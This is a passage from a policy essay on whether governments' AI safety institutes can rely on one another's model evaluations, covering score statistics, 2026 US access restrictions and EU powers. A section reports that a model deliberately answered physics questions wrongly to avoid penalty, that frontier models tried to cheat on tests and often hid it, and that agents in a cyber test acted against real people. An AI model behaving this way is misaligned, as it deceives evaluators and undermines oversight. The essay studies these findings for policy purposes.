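Chance also limits what a run of failures can prove. A model that succeeds on 3% of a certain type of task would still fail 100 randomly chosen ones in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred failures therefore don't rule out a success rate of up to about 3%. That rate could be enough for an attacker, who would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

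### How far apart two sound scores can be

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes test the same version of a model in exactly the same way. Each draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool, with no task in both samples, and the model's true success rate across the pool is 40%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores varies more, because both can be off:

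1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.136

The two scores will therefore be within about 14 points of each other 95% of the time. The British institute could report 46% and the Canadian one 34% without either having made a mistake. A gap of 10 points or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

Each institute would need about 740 tasks to reduce the range to 5 points either way. Using the same 100 tasks would also reduce it, with less testing. Suppose the model always solves 30 of them, never solves 50, and solves the other 20 half the time. The average is still 40%, but the institutes' results can differ only on those 20 tasks, so the range falls to about 6 points either way.

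Shared tasks therefore make it easier to notice a fault in one institute's grading software. Separate samples are better for estimating the model's overall ability, because together they cover 200 tasks. Institutes should share tasks if they want to check each other's methods, and divide them up if they want to know more about the model.

Scores can change even when one team repeats its own test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a full rerun of one model on the same 15 tasks with identical settings. The average score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, even with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to make the model's answers less random.

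Better statistical methods can extract more information from the same data. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks with a method that also estimates how difficult each question is. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. An institute could use the difficulty estimates to judge whether a foreign institute's sample of questions was unusually easy.

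### Models that notice tests or cheat on them

The documents in a patent search are the same whoever reads them, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any sign that a model knows it is being tested, and warns that a model may have noticed without mentioning it.

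If a model can tell that it is being tested, this mainly undermines findings that it lacks an ability or a harmful tendency. The model can hide an ability or behave unusually well, but it cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for 475 runs of each model, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed.

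AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes results on what models can do. As far as it knows, cheating has not inflated those results, but it cannot rule out that its reviewers missed a case. Asking the models would not settle whether they cheated, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An institute that relies on another's high score therefore needs either the transcripts or good reason to trust the people who read them.

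METR also measures time horizons, but it uses the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates from the same runs because the scoring rules differed.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
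| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A second institute that received only the usual figure could not have worked out the other two. With the transcripts, it could apply its own rule on cheating without rerunning any tasks. The uncertainty would remain, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

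### Which results travel well

The easiest finding to reuse is that a model has a dangerous ability, when the test produced something others can check. If American testers report that a model wrote a working attack on a piece of software, their British colleagues can run the attack on a copy of that software. They do not have to trust the original run, much as the American examiner does not have to trust the search that found the plumbing manual. They would still need the transcript to check that the model had not copied the attack from the internet, and the institutes would need a secure way to exchange such material.

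Tests with fixed questions and automatic grading are fairly easy for another institute to reuse, especially when the model is open-weight. A second institute with the questions, code and transcripts could rerun 20 questions out of 200 and compare the answers one by one. That would probably reveal a widespread fault in the grading with about a tenth of the computation, but it could easily miss an error in a handful of questions.

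Results for agents vary much more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. An institute planning to use a different scaffold could probably reuse a ranking from CORE-Bench Hard, but not one from Online-Mind2Web. The paper recommends testing a model with several scaffolds to learn about the model itself, and reporting how much the conclusions change.

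An institute can reuse another's finding that a model lacks a capability if the report shows that the testers tried hard to raise the model's score and that the score had levelled off. Even then, the finding applies only if the model has not since become more capable. An institute in Nairobi reusing a six-month-old result for a closed model would need the developer or the original testers to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. For an open-weight model, it could check that the files were the same, but users might have added training or tools that the testers never tried.

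Tests of safeguards become outdated quickly. If testers get around a filter, they prove that it had a weakness on the day of the test, but the developer may fix it the following week. If they find no way around it, that is only weak evidence that the filter is secure, because attackers can keep trying after the testers stop.

Tests of what a model tends to do are probably the hardest to reuse. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with ordinary users, and small changes in the instructions can affect its behaviour. METR thinks the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so even a carefully measured cheating rate may not apply to another institute's tests. When people judge whether an answer is acceptable, local law and language can also change the result. For these tests, a second institute may get more use from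 the tasks and transcripts than from the score, because it can grade the same behaviour by its own standards.

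## Who controls which governments can test a model?

A patent applicant shows the application to every office from which they want a patent, and after about 18 months anyone can read it. An AI company, however, can release a new model in Canada or Kenya without asking that country's AI safety institute. It can also let some governments but not others test the model early, unless its own government intervenes. In 2026 the US government intervened several times, and Britain's institute lost early access to some American models. Governments had resisted patent proposals that might bind them to foreign results, but in this dispute Britain only wanted permission to run its own tests.

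### The June order

The American centre also depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they plan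 to release them to "other trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of models.

It does not mention foreign governments or their institutes. Suppose a developer gives American agencies a model on 1 September, lets them use the full 30 days, and treats the British institute as one of the other partners. The British testers would receive the model on 1 October, the same day as the first American companies. If testing took three weeks, those companies would have been using the model for three weeks by the time the testers reported.

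The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But ten days after the order, the government used a power that did not require consent.

### The export ban

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

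The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU negotiated for weeks to secure an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Both lobbied for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cited reports that Washington would not restore British access, and that European and American officials had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme without agreeing on one.

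On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. In the same week the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch.

CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early users, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A single government letter had just taken two of Anthropic's products offline, which would make the government's requests harder for developers to refuse.

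### Limits on publication

The US government also restricted what its own testers could publish. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal said the directive reflected growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

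Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June, asking the White House in a letter to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that the centre's public reports had warned companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

The pause was only partial, since the centre published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July. In August officials met developers to settle the new review process, but the White House would not release the framework, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

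Other governments can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it themselves. They need American help most with closed American models, and the new process makes the results on those models the most likely to stay secret.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give the British institute access beforehand. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

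On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official gave as reasons that the models came from American companies, that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

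The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that American hospitals use, each additional group with access could find them before the hospitals fix them. But British hospitals may use the same software, and without access their government would learn of the danger later. The claim about policy is harder to accept, because only weeks earlier the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The claim could be true if American agencies had finished reviewing that model first.

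In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. So for much of September, the institute could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even with access. The American official did not cite the incident as a reason, and several other organisations had similar incidents.

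The Cabinet Office mainly argued that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. Chatham House had argued in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence available in a shared crisis. A second team may also find a danger that the first missed, although the British could still provide much of that benefit by testing after the Americans but before the public release.

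### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request. Developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), though they were still not required to.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual gap may have been longer, especially as Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. Writing in mid-November, they treated access as restored but thought the institute could no longer take it for granted.

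The British government has since sought broader international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such an agreement would help with access only if it committed governments to let one another's institutes test models.

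### What the EU can demand

Britain would need new legislation to compel a developer to hand over a model. The EU already has such a law, the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if this information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

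Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers were to start on 2 August 2026. When the Commission negotiated over Mythos that spring, it could not yet have fined Anthropic for refusing.

The EU's powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they do not guarantee a test before release. They apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and the Act does not require the AI Office to approve each model first. A developer that releases a model only to selected American companies may remain outside their scope for months. The developer could also decide not to offer the model in Europe if the AI Office's demands became too burdensome.

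American export controls could also conflict with a European demand for access to a model. Mayer Brown explains that the June directive treated remote use of a model through an API as an export, even though the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada has challenged the directive in court. If the new interpretation survives and the department imposes another ban, a developer could face a European fine for refusing the AI Office access or an American penalty for granting it without a licence.

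Other countries would not automatically benefit from what the AI Office learned. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Most safety institutes are not regulators, so they might not qualify.

### A conclusion without the evidence

Suppose the NSA decides that a new model falls below its threshold, and an American official tells the Canadian institute that the model is "not covered". The Canadians would not know where the threshold was, which tasks the model failed or how large its computing budget was. They would also need to remember that the classification concerns only cyber abilities, not biological weapons.

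The missing details can change how informative the result is. Suppose one in ten new models has a particular dangerous ability, and the American test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of having it. If the test detects it only half the time, the chance is about 5%. The Canadians cannot tell which detection rate applies, so they would have to guess from the agency's reputation.

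Americans outside the government have a similar problem, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which already handle classified work, assess the evaluation standards, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. An independent assessor could give foreign institutes some assurance without showing them the secret tests, but they would still have to trust an American body.

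The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks secrecy also encourages suspicion of favouritism or lax testing when the government clears a model. It accepts that the government should keep secret any details that could help an attacker. A Semafor commentator defends keeping the guidelines private, arguing that their real use is to give the US government a head start in cyber attack and defence. If so, sharing the results with allies would give away part of that head start.

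The June ban shows that secrecy can also make a finding of danger hard to check. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed what it believed to be the underlying report and concluded that the technique exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Mayer Brown cites public reports of a more serious problem, access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write attacks on them.

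A British tester with access to the model and knowledge of the technique could have tried it and seen what the model produced. Instead, the allies were affected by a finding they could not examine.

### What the Network could share

The Network's members include close intelligence allies of the United States and countries with looser ties to it. If, for illustration, each of nine partners had a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%, compared with 2% if the secret were shared with only one partner. A government may therefore agree to share something with the UK but refuse to share it with the whole Network.

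**Unpatched software flaws.** Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software during a test. Other governments have good reason to want to know, since their own hospitals may use the same software. But until the manufacturer has a fix, any government that learns of the flaw could use it to attack those hospitals, and some might want to keep it for their own spies. The testers should tell the manufacturer first and partner governments soon afterwards, then give those governments the full technical details once a fix is ready. The June order created an American clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. The clearinghouse could also warn allies, although the order does not assign it that task.

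When one institute finds a way around a model's safeguards, another institute needs the exact technique to check the finding or test the developer's fix. The technique may also work on other companies' models. If it leaks, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. The case for sharing it is strongest among the few institutes testing the same model, and members without access to that model have less need for it.

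A government can use a model's evaluation score to decide how urgently to strengthen its defences. Publishing the score might show criminals which model to use, and a developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it. But the Kimi K3 assessment already included such scores for the best American models. Giving partners similar figures for newer models, along with the computing budget and margin of error, would probably do little harm.

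**Details of biological and chemical tests.** Seeing a model's correct instructions for making a nerve agent would do little to help a partner protect itself, and a leak could do lasting harm. The Canadian proposal for selective disclosure would withhold such material from the public. Within the Network, a few cleared specialists could inspect the questions and transcripts at the institute that ran the test, then tell the other members whether this evidence supports the institute's conclusion.

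An institute may be embarrassed to report accidents during testing, and a detailed account could expose weaknesses in its security. But institutes that run similar tests could easily repeat one another's mistakes. The British institute published an account of its own incident and the changes it made in response. An institute that is just starting to test agents could adopt those changes without access to any secret model.

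Early access to the model itself is the most useful thing for institutes to share and the hardest to get. They cannot pass it to one another without the consent of the developer and possibly the developer's government, so Britain could not have solved its problem in September by asking the American centre for a copy.

### Countries without laboratories or access

Kenya belongs to the Network, but no Kenyan company makes leading models, and the Kenyan government has little influence over the companies that do. Kenya's position could worsen if the US government formally ranked its allies. The New Statesman (2026) describes a scenario in which Britain is in the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and most European countries are in the second. A country outside both groups would have to wait for a model's public release or rely on what others chose to tell it.

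Such a country can at least test open-weight models. The best of these now trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. A published result on a closed model therefore gives some warning of what anyone may soon be able to download. If British testers reported in April that a newly released closed model could carry out a certain attack, Kenya could plan for an open model with similar abilities between August and November. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

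Open models are also more dependable, because nobody can switch off a copy that an institute has already downloaded. An institute can test a closed model after its public release if the developer offers it in the institute's country. It would normally have to test with the safeguards on, so it would learn what ordinary users can do but much less about what a determined attacker might achieve. If the United States imposed another export ban, the institute could lose access halfway through testing.

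Before a closed model is released, the country would depend on British reports, independent testers and the developer. A developer is usually more believable when it admits that its model can do something dangerous than when it says the model cannot, because the admission may bring restrictions on its product. But companies have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful.

Several such countries could ask for access together. Chatham House recommends more cooperation among middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI industry of their own. A developer might ignore a request from Kenya alone but find it harder to refuse a group of countries with many customers, particularly if they proposed one shared team in a secure laboratory, because the developer would then deal with only one set of testers. The countries would need to agree in advance on who ran the tests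 and what evidence each government could see. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a conclusion from their shared team that they could not check.

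## Where does the analogy break, and what kinds of reliance remain possible?

Wider access would let more institutes test a model, but relying on a foreign test would still be riskier than relying on a foreign patent search. Mistakes in a safety test do more damage abroad than mistakes in a patent search, and they can be harder to undo. Institutes test far fewer models than patent offices examine inventions, they have no agreed standard for a safe model, and most of them can only advise. Developers can also often choose who tests their models.

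### Mistakes that cross borders

If the Japanese office wrongly lets the engineer patent every gel valve with a spring, Japanese farmers may pay too much for valves, but a factory in Ohio can still make them for American customers. Foreign companies that export to Japan lose some sales, but most of the harm falls on the Japanese public. The office therefore has its own reasons to search well, and other offices benefit when they read its file.

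A model that one institute wrongly clears can do harm anywhere. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it, and that AI-written phishing messages can target people in any country.

The right to disagree with a foreign finding is less valuable for AI safety than for patents. India could refuse the Glivec patent, and Indian companies could then go on making the drug. If Canada rejected a foreign finding that a model was safe and banned the model at home, people elsewhere could still use it to attack Canadian hospitals.

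Cross-border harm also weakens each country's incentive to test. Suppose a test costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 30 worldwide, 20% of it in the country that could run the test. The worldwide benefit exceeds the cost by 20, but the testing country would pay 10 to avoid a harm of 6, so it will not test alone. Other countries would avoid the remaining 24 without paying. If countries can rely on whoever tests first, each has a reason to wait.

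Sharing the cost would solve this. If every country paid in proportion to the harm it avoided, the testing country would pay 2 and gain 6. The test would be worthwhile for it even if the others contributed only slightly more than 4 in total. A country that expected to suffer more than a third of the harm would test without any help.

Without such an agreement, the country might choose a cheaper test instead.

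| | Light test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 10 |
| Harm prevented worldwide | 15 | 30 |
| Net gain to the world | 13 | 20 |
| Harm prevented in the testing country (20%) | 3 | 6 |
| Net gain to the testing country | 1 | −4 |

The light test is the better choice for the country doing the testing, although the world would gain more from the thorough one. Under-testing may be hard to notice because the country would still produce a report. Every country that relied on that report would be relying on a test that suited the tester's budget.

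Some governments pay for thorough tests anyway. Britain's institute gives its government expertise and early warnings, benefits that the example leaves out. Patent offices avoid much of the funding problem by charging applicants for searches. AI developers could also pay for tests, although a tester that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise that developer's models.

### What a recall can undo

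A court can cancel the engineer's patent years after it was granted. Competitors can start making the valve the day after the cancellation, though they may never recover the sales they lost while the patent was in force.

A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with two in June. The European Commission's enforcement powers have included recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But nobody can recall an open-weight model from every computer it has been downloaded to, and withdrawing either kind of model does not undo an attack that has already happened.

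How much an institute should rely on a foreign test depends partly on whether repeating the test would prevent more expected harm than it would cost. Suppose the test found nothing dangerous, but there is a 2% chance that it missed something. If a missed danger would cause harm of 500, the expected harm is 10. If repeating the test would catch half of the missed dangers, it would prevent expected harm of 5, so it would be worth doing at a cost of 3.

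If the developer can withdraw the model after only a fifth of the harm has occurred, the expected harm falls to 2 and the repeat test prevents only 1, which is less than the test costs. So an institute has more reason to rely on a foreign result when the model is closed than when the developer plans to publish its weights.

A developer could make reliance safer by offering a model in closed form first and publishing its weights some months later. Users and outside testers would then have time to find mistakes while the developer could still correct them. This would help less with dangers that cause most of their harm at once, such as a single biological attack.

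### Few models and little time

Patent offices handle millions of applications a year, while safety institutes test only a handful of major models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025) reports that the British institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluation reports from April 2025 to September 2026, one covering both DeepSeek and Qwen models.

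Work-sharing saves patent offices a little effort on each of many files. The offices also have enough files to measure the quality of a partner's work, as the UK office did when its reviewers compared 315 pairs of British and European searches.

Institutes have much less evidence. Suppose a Canadian team repeated the British tests on 16 models and found that the British had missed nothing serious. The true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 17%, because a tester with that rate would have about a 5% chance of missing nothing serious on 16 models. After 315 models with no serious misses, the upper limit would be about 1%. Institutes therefore cannot rely on track records alone to decide whom to trust, and have to look closely at how their partners work.

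Governments can afford to spend far more on each model than a patent office spends on each application. They could reasonably assign two or three teams to each of a dozen models a year, even though assigning five examiners to every patent application would be extravagant. Time limits repeated evaluation more than money does. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other experts drafted, gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluation methods. If three institutes each took that long, one after another, they would need 12 weeks.

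*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will object to giving several institutes the same information and going through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. It suggests that institutes could specialise. If one tested cyber abilities, another biology and a third autonomy, all at the same time, they could finish in four weeks. But each subject would then have only one team looking for problems, so no other team would catch what it missed.

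### A scale without agreed limits

Patent offices disagree about medicines and software, but they share core tests such as novelty and inventive step. Governments have no similar set of shared tests for AI safety. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), some jurisdictions emphasise what a model can do, while others emphasise access controls or human oversight.

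The EU's Code tells each developer to define and justify its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which it considers a model's risks acceptable. Even within Europe, then, two companies could follow the Code, get identical test results and reach different conclusions about whether the risks are acceptable.

Some limits may also be secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exclude national security, which governments frequently regulate through unpublished documents.

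CSIS suggests that institutes could get around the disagreement by developing a common scale. Each government could then choose its own threshold according to how much risk it accepts, as governments already do for cars and aircraft. Suppose British testers find that a model can usually complete hacking tasks that take an expert 12 hours. Two governments could both use that measurement, even though one that takes precautions at 8 hours would act on it and one that takes them at 16 hours would not.

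Patent history supports this approach, because offices have shared searches for decades without completing a treaty on common legal standards. Imprecise measurement is a bigger obstacle to reliance than the lack of a common limit. If the British estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 40 hours, as METR's was for GPT-5.6 Sol, neither government could tell whether its limit had been crossed.

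### Advice and decisions

An invention has no patent until a patent office grants one, but a developer can usually release a model before a safety institute has evaluated it. A patent office can therefore wait for a foreign report without exposing the public to a bad patent, but if a safety institute waits, the public may be exposed to a dangerous model in the meantime.

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects to this default because the default leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous. It quotes the British institute's warning that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". A foreign government that treated such an evaluation as approval would be ignoring that warning.

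Even a finding of danger may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports from government institutes, universities and other outside evaluators, and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. In a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

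Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so, particularly where an explanation would help attackers. Still, if British findings often lead to no visible change in Britain, a Canadian institute should not assume that someone has dealt with the danger.

The advisory role makes some kinds of sharing easier. Nobody gains or loses a legal right when a Canadian institute uses a British score to advise its government, so the score does not have to meet the standards of a court. Governments can also use the score for their own decisions, such as whether to let officials use a model.

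### Choosing the tester

Critics of the plan to write the PPH into the patent treaty feared that applicants would choose search authorities that found less prior art. AI developers have even more freedom, because they can decide which outsiders see a model before its release and often do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally, and they funded some of the outside organisations that helped evaluate their models.

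Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of three testers would miss it 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the developer can try all three and publish only the most favourable result, it has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.7³). If it has to disclose all three results and any finding of danger counts, the chance that the danger is missed falls to 2.7% (0.3³), because all three testers would have to miss it.

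Full disclosure would lead to more false alarms. If three testers each wrongly reported a danger in 5% of safe models, and their errors were independent, about 14% of safe models would get at least one false alarm. Institutes could catch many of these by having another team try to reproduce the dangerous result.

Trager and colleagues describe a similar rule in export control, where countries agree not to "undercut" one another, so a buyer refused by one cannot simply find a more willing seller. Institutes could likewise agree to ask whether another institute has found a problem before issuing a favourable report.

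In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht proposes that bodies with no stake in the evaluation business, such as safety institutes, should hire the evaluation companies. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one. It might also reduce exaggeration. Leicht argues that evaluation companies have an incentive to produce dramatic findings that attract attention from the media and founders.

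### Proposals for AI reliance

Several published proposals and existing rules would let one body use another's work on AI safety. They differ in what that body would rely on and who could refuse.

| Arrangement | What one body relies on | Who may refuse | Difference it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition between the British institute and the EU AI Office | The other's measurement of a model's risks | Either body | No agreed thresholds |
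| Certification of jurisdictions | A country's system for regulating AI | The certifying organisation | Cross-border harm and lenient testers |
| External evaluation under the EU Code | Tests by independent evaluators, or an earlier assessment of a similar model | The developer may choose another way to comply, and the AI Office may find that it has not complied | Testers who cannot make binding decisions |
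| California's rule on equivalent federal standards | Federal requirements for reporting incidents | California may decline to accept them, and the developer may follow the state rules | No agreed standards |

### Measurements shared between London and Brussels

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that the British institute and the EU AI Office align how they measure risks so that each can recognise the other's measurements. They also list mutual recognition of evaluation results as a possible form of collaboration. Each side would still set its own risk thresholds and separately run tests that involve highly sensitive information. Although the proposal uses the word "recognition", it is closer to reliance, since the AI Office could accept a British measurement and still reach a different conclusion about the model.

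This fits the idea of a common measuring stick, and it could save time if the two bodies also agreed on who would test which model, as the brief suggests. The brief recommends starting with a memorandum of understanding. It is an overview and doesn't address what would happen if one side doubted the other's result. A workable agreement would need to let each side question the other's measurements and see enough of the evidence to do so.

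The two bodies are unequal partners in testing. The AI Office had done no technical evaluations by March 2025, so at that time recognition would have run in only one direction. The Office did run tests in the Network's later exercises, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of an institution that runs tests designed by others.

The different legal roles of the British institute and the AI Office could cause more trouble. A developer gives the institute access voluntarily, while the AI Office can investigate and fine it. If a British measurement could lead to a European fine, developers might show the institute less. The two bodies could reduce this risk by agreeing that a British result may prompt an AI Office investigation but may not be the only evidence for a penalty. Separating the sensitive tests would also protect developers'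 secrets, but those tests cover some of the dangers governments most want to know about.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify that a country's regulation meets minimum standards, rather than compare individual tests. One possible standard would require the country to license companies that train the most powerful models and to have the company or outsiders evaluate each of those models. Each country would decide how to meet the standards in its own law.

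The treaty's members appoint international patent search authorities in a similar way, by looking mainly at staff and procedures. Unlike appointment, certification would come with a strong incentive, because participating countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

In the cost example, the country that would lose 4 by running a thorough test would now run it if it would lose more than 4 without its certificate. A developer would also gain less by moving to a country with lenient testers, because it could lose access to the largest markets.

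Countries might be slow to punish a trading partner, so the paper suggests requiring every certified country to write the import and export restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. The paper acknowledges that this would be harder to negotiate, and that the system could unravel if a few large markets left.

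Certification still depends on agreement about minimum standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin with a very partial consensus. According to the longer report, controlling trade in software is also harder than stopping aircraft or ships. Someone in a certified country could download an open-weight model from an uncertified country without a customs check.

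Countries could still run independent checks alongside a certificate. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' safety oversight itself, even though an international organisation also audits it. A country with good testers could accept certificates for most purposes and test the few models that worried it most. But if large countries routinely ignored the certificates, others would have less reason to earn one.

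### External tests under the EU Code

The EU Code is the most detailed of these arrangements and is already in use. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign and show compliance by other means. Signing does not protect a developer completely, because following the Code is not, by its own terms, "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

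Developers that follow the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition does not mention nationality, so a foreign safety institute could apparently qualify. A British test could then both inform British advice and help a developer meet its European obligations, saving one round of testing.

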